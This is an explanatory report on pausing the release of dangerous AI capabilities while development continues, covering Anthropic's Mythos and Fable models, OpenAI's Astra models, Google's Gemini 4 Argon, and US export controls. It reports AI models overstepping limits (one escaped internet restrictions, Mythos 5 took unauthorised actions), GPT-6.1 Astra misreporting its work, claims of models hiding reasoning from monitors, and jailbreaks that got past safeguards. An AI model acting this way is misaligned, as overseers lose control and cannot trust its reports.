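# Pausing the release and demonstration of dangerous AI capabilities while development continues

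## What would such a pause stop, and what would it leave running?

A release pause halts the release and demonstration of dangerous AI capabilities while training and internal use continue. "Dangerous" usually means skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. These skills tend to appear first in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build and sell these models. Suppose one of them finds that its newest model can break into well-defended networks. Under a release pause, the company would not sell access to the model, and under a strict one it would not publish the finding either. Its engineers could still use the model every day, and the company could train a stronger one.

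The release pause therefore differs from the "AI pause" that people have argued about since 2023, which meant not building stronger models. The difference is clearest if we follow a model from training until anyone can download it.

### The stages of a model's life

In training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Staff, sometimes joined by invited outsiders, then test the model internally to find out what it can do, but they may well miss some of its abilities. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that developers may discover a model's abilities, good and bad, by putting it to work inside the company.

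Internal deployment is the use of a model within the company that developed it. The model might write code, run experiments or do AI research, possibly with weaker safeguards than a customer would encounter. Companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, and are never released to the public. Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to its developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively", since a model on public sale can also do privileged work inside the company. That is a fair point about oversight, but a release pause concerns only the models that the paper calls unreleased.

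Up to this stage, outsiders cannot use the model, and they can learn what it does only if the company announces something or an employee leaks it. Limited access lets selected outside organisations use the model, and general release opens it to any paying or registered user. After general release, the capability soon becomes visible because so many people are experimenting with the model. The weights remain on the developer's machines, so the developer can still watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It gives up that control when it publishes the weights for download.

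The last two steps can come close together. The Chinese company Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model and put it online on 16 July 2026, then released the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Even then, few people could run the model themselves, since Moonshot recommends running it on a cluster of at least 64 specialised chips.

Many models are never released, and some are used only inside the company that built them, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Meta, for example, used its TestGen-LLM tool only on the code of Instagram and Facebook. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. One participant expected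 companies to hold back a large model and sell cheaper ones made from it by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies may therefore do some of what a release pause would require anyway, for commercial rather than safety reasons.

### Showing a capability and giving access to it

A developer can demonstrate a capability by publishing evidence that a model has it, without letting anyone use the model. Demonstrating the capability and giving access to the model are separate decisions, so a developer can do either, both, or neither.

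| | The public can use the model | The public cannot use the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer has shown the capability** | Kimi K3, announced and online the same day | Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, which Anthropic described publicly but opened only to selected partners |
| **The developer has not shown it** | Possibly Gemini's ability to break into company networks, between May and September 2026 | GPT-4 while only OpenAI and its testers had it |

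The bottom-left cell is the hard one to fill. After an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported on 18 September 2026 that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cybersecurity skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* describes the incident without specifying whether the public could use the version tested, so the example is tentative. Still, the cell is probably not empty. If developers learn about capabilities partly through use, some released models have abilities that nobody has noticed yet, and a release pause cannot hold back a capability that the developer does not know about.

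Real policies often restrict either release or demonstration, but not both. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos but not demonstrations of its capabilities. A rule against publishing dangerous results, with no limit on sales, would restrict demonstration but not release.

### What piles up behind the pause

A company that keeps building AI models but stops releasing them accumulates a stockpile, which can include the weights of unreleased models, the software flaws those models have found, and unpublished research results. A software flaw loses most of its value as a weapon once the vendor repairs it. Research results are ideas, so employees can take them elsewhere from memory. The weights last longest and are the easiest to compare to a weapon in storage.

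The comparison with a warhead is only partly good. Stealing a warhead removes it, but a thief can steal model weights by copying a file. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can easily make more copies. A stolen warhead also stays roughly as powerful as it was, whereas Karnofsky (2023) argues in *We're Not Ready* that if a stolen model became widely available, it would be hard to rule out its becoming more dangerous later through better fine-tuning, new tools or new ways of prompting it. In one respect stolen weights are less of a threat, because a copy of a very large model is of little use without the chips to run it, as Kimi K3's hardware requirements show.

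The biggest difference, for a release pause, is that a warhead in a bunker does nothing, while a model deployed internally is in use, possibly to develop its own successor. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because what a company does with its best model now affects which models exist next year, and how soon. A company could avoid this by storing the weights and not running them, but a release pause would not require that.

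### Measuring the gap

The distance between what a developer uses and what the public can use is the internal-public gap. The simplest measure of it, for a single model, is a subtraction of dates:

$$G_{\text{time}} = t_{\text{general release}} - t_{\text{first internal use}}$$

For GPT-4 the gap was about six months. For Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice-generating model, it was over a year. Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI finished the model in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. When a model has not been released yet, the formula gives only a minimum. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from mid-2026, dates the first internal deployment of Mythos to 24 February and finds no public release four months later, so the gap was at least four months. The formula can't be used for a model that is never released, because there is no release date to count to.

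Usually only the developer knows when internal use of a model began, and the line between testing a model and using it is blurry, especially when the work is AI research. For the release date, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends recording four dates for each model: when it is announced, when it becomes available as a hosted service, when its weights are published, and when a particular group of users actually gets it running. Under a release pause, the announcement and the hosted service could be years apart.

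The formula also has a blind spot. It follows one model, while the company may have moved on to a better one. A second measure compares the best models on each side at a given time $t$, where $C$ is a score on some common test:

$$G_{\text{capability}}(t) = C(\text{best model in internal use at } t) - C(\text{best generally released model at } t)$$

The research group Epoch AI already makes this kind of comparison between released models. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, or four months, which is about two points a month. If a company's internal progress ran at the same rate, a six-month release pause that began with no gap between its internal and released models would end with a gap of about 12 points. This estimate is crude, and it would be too low if the unreleased models sped up the company's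 research.

Outsiders cannot properly measure the gap between released and unreleased capabilities, because they lack reliable information about the unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially difficult to assess. Even a published test score might mislead, since the version used internally can have fewer safeguards, more computing power and better tools than the version tested. A test score for an unreleased model is also a demonstration of its capabilities, so a strict release pause would forbid publishing the scores the public would need to judge how large the gap had become.

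### Four kinds of pause

The best-known request for a pause concerned training rather than release. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be "public and verifiable" and that governments impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4, and it said it was not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

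Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a much broader pause later that year. He wrote that if everyone shared his views of the risk, the world would stop making general improvements in AI beyond the state of the art, building more of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and developing the algorithmic advances that contribute to such improvements. The pause would lift when developers could show how to go some way further with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought the world might spend decades either paused or moving in small steps.

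A conditional pause falls between these, because work stops only when a model crosses an agreed threshold. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) sets out such a scheme for several developers at once. Karnofsky thought conditional pauses were the most likely to win wide support, because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what would count as danger.

| | Showing a dangerous capability | Releasing an existing model | Using it internally | Training stronger models | More AI chips, better algorithms |
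|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | Forbidden in the strict version | Forbidden if dangerous | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Training pause | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden above a set level | Allowed |
| Conditional pause | Allowed | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Forbidden after a failed safety test, until safeguards are adequate | Depends on the terms |
| Full halt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, except to advance AI generally | Forbidden | Forbidden |

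The measures in the first and last rows hardly overlap. A company could fully comply with Karnofsky's halt and still sell all its existing models. Under a release pause, it could keep training models as fast as its chips allow.

This explains why he was so dismissive of the split. Among the ways a campaign for a pause might go wrong, Karnofsky listed "totally mis-aimed regulation", and his example was restricting the deployment of large language models but not their training. He worried that cautious people might leave AI development under such rules while less cautious people raced ahead. His point about theft bears on this too: if someone can steal the weights, then training a slightly bigger model adds to the risk whether or not the developer ever sells it. He was less sure about partial pauses as a group, and said he found it hard to tell whether they would be good. (He also disclosed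 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

The objection is strong if the aim is to prevent dangerous models from existing, or to keep a developer from losing control of one, but much weaker if the aim is to stop someone who buys access to this year's model from using it in a cyberattack. Even *Beware delaying public deployment*, which argues against holding models back while development continues, accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term.

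The debate in 2026 has still mostly been about development. In June Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, which the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes with some scepticism. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and argues for slowing it. Lifland (2026) replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

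Anthropic's actions that November come closer to a release pause. The company paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports more narrowly that it put off releasing "some" frontier models until its systems for catching misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continued, but Anthropic also delayed its next large training run by six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research. These delays slowed development a little, which a pure release pause would not do.

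No one appears to have proposed, as a single named policy, that developers stop releasing and demonstrating dangerous capabilities while development continues unrestricted. Existing policies cover only parts of this. *Beware delaying public deployment*, which is critical of such delays, comes closest to an inventory of them. It lists measures that have delayed public release or could delay it, including Anthropic's decision on Mythos, US government restrictions on two other models, and European and American state laws that attach conditions to release. One of these laws, California's SB 53, may delay access but also increases disclosure, because it requires large developers to publish a report assessing catastrophic risks before they release a frontier model.

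## What have AI companies held back, and what did they go on doing?

OpenAI set the precedent in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. The company published a paper and some samples but withheld the full model, warning that people could use it to mass-produce propaganda. The Blaze recalled this warning when Anthropic gave a similar one about Mythos.

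OpenAI then released GPT-2's weights in stages. It published the smallest of the four versions, with 124 million weights, straight away. A version with 355 million weights followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between stages, the company shared larger versions with a few research groups and looked for signs of misuse. In November it reported no strong evidence of any. By then OpenAI was withholding little, because two researchers from Brown University had trained and published their own copy of the full model in August.

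The staged release of GPT-2 took almost nine months and did not stop OpenAI from building a better model. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger, followed in 2020. OpenAI never published its weights and let approved applicants use it through a hosted service. That change mattered more in the long run than the staged release, because a company that only rents out access to a model can decide what each customer gets, and the restrictions of 2026 all depend on that control.

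### Claude Mythos Preview

*Beware delaying public deployment* dates Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview to 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it would not release it publicly until it had safeguards for the most dangerous capabilities. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the concern was that the model could find security flaws and write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws.

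Anthropic described Mythos Preview's capabilities in a 244-page system card (a document describing how a company tested a model and what it found), a risk report and a technical write-up. The model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*. Anthropic engineers with no security training set the model to work overnight and found complete exploits in the morning.

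The publicity was deliberate. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for dangers, told Axios that he expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months and that the security industry needed to know.

Although the public could read about the model, Anthropic at first let only members of Project Glasswing use it. The programme was meant to give defenders a head start on fixing widely used software. Most of the eleven outside launch partners were technology companies: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two were the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* adds "over 40 additional organizations"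 that build or maintain critical software. Axios counted the eleven partners among the 40-odd, so the first group numbered either a little over 40 or a little over 50.

Members could use the model to scan and secure their own code and open-source systems. They accessed it through services hosted by Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a chunk of text, often part of a word), though Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, which would bring the total to roughly 200.

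Internal use and training both continued. Before the announcement, Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview internally and with an even smaller group of outsiders. Afterwards it trained Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and released each to vetted organisations.

Some Reddit users doubted the stated motive, bringing up GPT-2 and asking whether the secrecy was marketing. One suspected that the model was too expensive to run and perhaps not much good at anything except finding flaws. Prices partly support the point about cost, since Mythos 5.2 is stronger and costs about a third as much. But the same user accepted that the model could find and exploit old flaws, and the OpenBSD flaw was real enough that someone patched it. In 2019, OpenAI had no comparable evidence for the harm it predicted from GPT-2.

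Graham also told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The company's plans for the model were still open when it decided, after feedback from the first testers, how widely to share it, so it was not quite withdrawing a product that was ready for sale.

This complicates the arithmetic of the internal-public gap. For Mythos Preview itself there is no general release date to subtract from. The dates do allow three related measurements, all counted from 24 February:

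| Event | Date | Days since first internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, with access for Glasswing members | 7 April 2026 | 42 |
| Customers have Fable 5, a model of similar strength with safeguards | By the end of June 2026 | 126 at most |
| Any customer can use a Mythos model without those safeguards | Not by 5 December 2026 | 284 so far |

The middle row is an upper limit. Xataka (2026), a Spanish technology site, reports that Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June because of US export controls, so customers must already have had Fable 5 by then. People who wanted a better coding assistant therefore waited about four months or less, while those who wanted the hacking skills have waited more than nine months. A single figure for the gap would hide the longer wait for hacking skills, which are what a release pause is meant to withhold.

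### How Fable and Mythos came to share a model

After Glasswing, Anthropic could not easily sell Mythos Preview's skill at ordinary programming without its hacking ability, because both came from the same understanding of software. Withholding the whole general-purpose model also meant withholding everything harmless it could do.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model". Anthropic offers Fable broadly, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos goes to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists, who must apply through verification programmes. For the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Xataka lists the guarded areas as biology, cybersecurity and the development of AI models. Anthropic also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

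Ordinary users seem to lose little outside the areas the safeguards cover. On one test of scientific research done by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such differences to tasks where the safeguards intervene. In cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic publishes scores only for Mythos, so it publicly reports hacking abilities that only vetted customers can use.

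Those scores have an odd feature. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, with its safeguards removed:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

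Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 beat Mythos 5.1 on all three tests. Anthropic had recently considered Mythos 5.1 too risky for the public and limited it to a small set of vetted organisations. Anyone can buy Opus 5.5, and only its safeguards keep customers from using its greater hacking skill.

When Anthropic offers a model with safeguards instead of withholding it, every customer can test those safeguards and try to talk the model into misbehaving. This is probably still a sensible trade for most uses, since the alternative was to deny everybody a good programming tool. But the restriction is only as strong as the safeguards, and by November Anthropic was not satisfied with them.

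### OpenAI and the two Astra models

OpenAI split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In August 2026 it slowed the model's release because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, that level means the model could, given the right tools and access, find new flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without step-by-step human help. At the start of September OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached this level and said it would still release the model broadly. It would limit the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

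OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users. In testing, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had and had not done.

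Part of the trouble seems to have come from an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra's persistence. Earlier models tended to give up when a task became hard, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk that the model would keep going without authorization.

OpenAI was unhappy with how GPT-6.1 Astra itself behaved, whoever was using it, whereas Anthropic feared what customers might do with Mythos's capabilities. A release pause limited to dangerous capabilities might not have covered Astra, because its failings were in honesty and restraint rather than in any particular skill. Restricting a model to trusted users doesn't help much with such failings either, since even a careful user can get a false report from it.

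In Khaleej Times' *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026), Jain said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe for its own staff as well as for customers, but that the bar for shipping was "extremely high". That implies a lower bar for internal use, though she did not say how much lower.

OpenAI described the model's failings publicly but gave customers no access to it. Press reports left unclear whether employees kept using it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, to develop later GPT-6 models. Xataka also reported that OpenAI had dropped the launch for the time being but was continuing the research. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI spoke of a delay on 18 November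 and said its developers had needed more time to bring the model up to internal standards.

A separate halt at OpenAI that month covered work inside the company, which a release pause does not restrict. On 20 September, a different model that was still in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, testing and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

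### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's restriction was the mildest and shortest of these. When *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September, only selected outside partners could use it, through the Fairwind Program, which gives early access to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. Google said it needed a phased approach to release capabilities at this level safely. It was still adjusting the model's guardrails with feedback from early testers and taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release (Help Net Security, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026).

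Fairwind was much bigger than Glasswing had been at its launch. It had more than 650 member organisations before Argon arrived, according to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Members had to use phishing-resistant logins and could give the model only to their internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (breaking into one's own systems to find weak points).

Google said publicly that Argon could find serious flaws, confirm them and patch them without human help. One of its examples was a flaw that exposed sensitive personal information in hospital software used around the world. Earlier frontier models had missed it. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw. Most of the evidence came from Google's own tests, and Xataka complained that outsiders could hardly check it while access was so limited.

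InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees were using Argon for programming and research before the public could. They used it to save memory in Google's data centres and to rewrite old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common errors. One rewrite, which was still under review, covered more than 800,000 lines of an operating system's core. Google's internal teams could also have a version without the cyber guardrails, as could the Fairwind members.

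On 13 October, 13 days after the model was announced, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses and consumers. The gap between employ
 access and public access was longer, because employees had been using the model before 30 September, but Google did not say when they started. The version without guardrails stayed with the vetted partners, and Google said it would admit hundreds more, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*.

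By the autumn, all three companies had adopted roughly the same practice of selling a guarded version to everyone and reserving the strongest hacking abilities for people they have checked. Caution is probably not their only reason. Xataka notes that in the same week OpenAI broke up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it attributed partly to people linked to Moonshot. Restricting access makes that kind of copying harder. Some models also go unreleased for reasons that have little to do with danger. In September, Google abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it had once promised for June, during what CNA calls a rocky stretch of delays and departures. The public sees no new model in each case, so it's hard to tell from outside whether a company is being cautious, running late or guarding a lead.

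### Models that stayed inside

Anthropic's "Model 2" comes closer to the situation that a release pause would create. The company disclosed the model in an August 2026 risk report, and it appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

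Anthropic reported that staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) and generating data. Nobody outside the company had access to Model 2. Anthropic publicly described it as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller step than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The company said it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability.

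On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous open questions in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). People could study the proof but not use the model. Two days earlier, OpenAI had said that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", so the company was not winding down its internal use.

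Mathematical proofs are safe to publish, which may be why AI companies publish them so readily. But rivals and governments still learn from a proof that a much stronger model exists. Anyone writing a rule against demonstrating dangerous capabilities would have to decide whether publishing such a proof counts as a demonstration, since the same general ability might also be useful for hacking or AI research.

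The companies have sometimes paused training as well. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before going back. Anthropic halted some development while it kept selling its existing models, which is nearly the reverse of a release pause.

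### What employees are said to be debating

On 24 November Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether future frontier models should stay internal. It cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the discussions. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, these people said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than anything the public could use. Some researchers wanted tight control over access to the strongest systems, perhaps with a limited release to business and research users. Others replied that internal use was itself a considerable risk.

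The disagreement also covered training. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One researcher argued that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking people, and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. Someone who believes that has little reason to favour a release pause, because the first people a model would trick are the staff who work with it.

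The companies said much less on the record. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that a model isn't safe just because it stays inside the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases even if that cost it money. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither statement, as reported, confirms that staff were considering internal-only models or describes how capable the unreleased models are. Those claims come from the unnamed sources, as does the claim that some advanced models hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

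Other evidence supports parts of the account. Model 2 and OpenAI's mathematical results show that stronger unreleased models exist, and Axios also reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The 1,386 signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* show that worry about the pace of development extends well beyond two dozen people. It is less certain how much stronger the unreleased models are. Anthropic described Model 2 in August as a modest step, and although the companies may have built something much better by November, no outsider can check. Two dozen sources are enough to show that the argument is going on, but too few to show which side most of the staff are on.

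### Anthropic's pause on general release

Amodei announced Anthropic's release pause six days after the Axios report. Press accounts disagree about the scope of the pause. Scripps News mentions no exceptions, while Business Today says it covers only some frontier models and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* says it covers only "some model launches".

If the pause covers every new frontier model, the public will get nothing stronger from Anthropic until it ends, but if it covers only some, the company could release another one next week without breaking its word. Two of the three accounts support the narrower reading, but none specifies which models are covered, so it's hard to be confident.

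The condition for ending the pause is also loosely defined. Business Today says only that Anthropic's defences against misuse must reach "a higher standard", and Entrepreneur says only that the current ones are too weak. Neither account mentions a test score or an outside judge, which would leave the decision to Anthropic. The condition fits the Fable arrangement, where only the safeguards keep ordinary customers from the skills reserved for Mythos users. It is less relevant to the problem OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, because a filter that catches malicious customers won't make a model more honest.

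The three accounts describe a pause on new models but no withdrawal of old ones, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its vetting. Anthropic's staff must wait 14 days before using a new model for research, but they can use it for safety and security work as soon as the company approves it for internal use. None of the accounts mentions any limit on showing what unreleased models can do.

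Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models both commercially and internally, according to Scripps News. Business Today reports that Anthropic may extend the six-week delay to its next large training run if it is unhappy with its progress by January. The accounts give no end date for the release pause.

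## What have governments required, and do their rules reach models kept inside?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google chose most of their restrictions themselves. But in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw foreign access to two models already on the market, and asked OpenAI to limit one it was about to release.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. This was 105 days after its staff first used Mythos Preview. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and met no objection.

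Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration then tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports, from a copy of the letter, that Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Officials speaking to the press cited the jailbreak. One told Axios that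 the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. That is close to the usual argument for a release pause, which is to hold a capability back while defenders prepare.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night. It called the order a misunderstanding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It added that the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by the leading companies.

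David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a different account from Anthropic's. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused a request to fix the problem or pull the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts.

Anthropic later tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also contained one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. But if the results are right, the order withheld nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, and it looks like an overreaction to this particular jailbreak. The wider worry was more reasonable,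 because Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a broad range of hacking skills at once.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide. Mythos 5 returned more slowly, and after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for the rest of its American and foreign Glasswing partners.

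In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. The company promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release.

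The controls restricted access but not demonstration. On the day Lutnick lifted them, Anthropic wrote publicly that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model.

### Did the order affect Anthropic's own staff?

The order restricted use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside Anthropic for some employees. It explicitly covered the company's foreign employees, whether they worked in the United States or abroad. It did not cover US citizens and permanent residents, who could legally have gone on using both models. In its two statements, Anthropic described what happened to customers but did not say whether those employees kept their access. The licence requirement named only these two models, so it did not stop the company from training a successor.

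The letter of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but for four more days they needed a licence to use Fable 5, the more guarded version of the same model. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for staff as well.

The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to the company's employees than to its customers. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. An employee who handles a model's weights is probably receiving technology in this sense, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, whereas a customer receives only answers to prompts and never sees the weights.

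The Commerce Department itself held in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

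Existing export law therefore gives a government a better case for restricting internal use than for restricting sales. But the law is poorly suited to safety because it distinguishes between staff by nationality rather than by what they do with the model. Rozenshtein points out that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department also used it without much deliberation. Jeffrey Kessler, one of its senior officials, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

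### The restriction on GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

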